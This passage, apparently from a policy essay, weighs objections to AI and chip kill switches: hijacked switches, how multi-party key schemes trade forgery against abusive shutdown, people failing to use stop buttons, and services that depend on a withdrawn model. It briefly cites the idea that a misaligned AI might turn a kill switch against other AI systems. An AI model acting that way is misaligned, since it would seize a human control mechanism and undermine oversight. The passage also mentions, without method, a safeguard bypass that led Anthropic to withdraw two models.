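Another objection is that attackers could take control of the switch. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch in a chip creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a built-in way to read messages and that researchers found to have serious flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off, but the risk is real. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a misaligned AI might use the switch against other AI systems.

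Petrie's reply is to divide control among several parties, but requiring more of them to sign makes permissions harder to forge and abusive shutdowns easier. Suppose five parties hold keys and three must sign each renewal. A thief then needs three keys to keep stolen chips running, and three parties must refuse to sign before honest users lose the use of their chips. If four must sign, the thief needs four keys, but any two parties can shut down everyone's chips by refusing.

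People may also fail to use a switch they have, as in Perez's 340 cases. He cites aviation research in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one. Training and publicity may help. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The rescue shows that bystanders can act in time, though it doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

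Finally, other services may depend on the system that stops. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the many people the order didn't cover. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

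TechRepublic raises the same concern about businesses that rely on a model covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These measures work only if the customer has prepared for them. The online shop could keep an older model ready and test it regularly, or make sure its staff can process payments without an agent.
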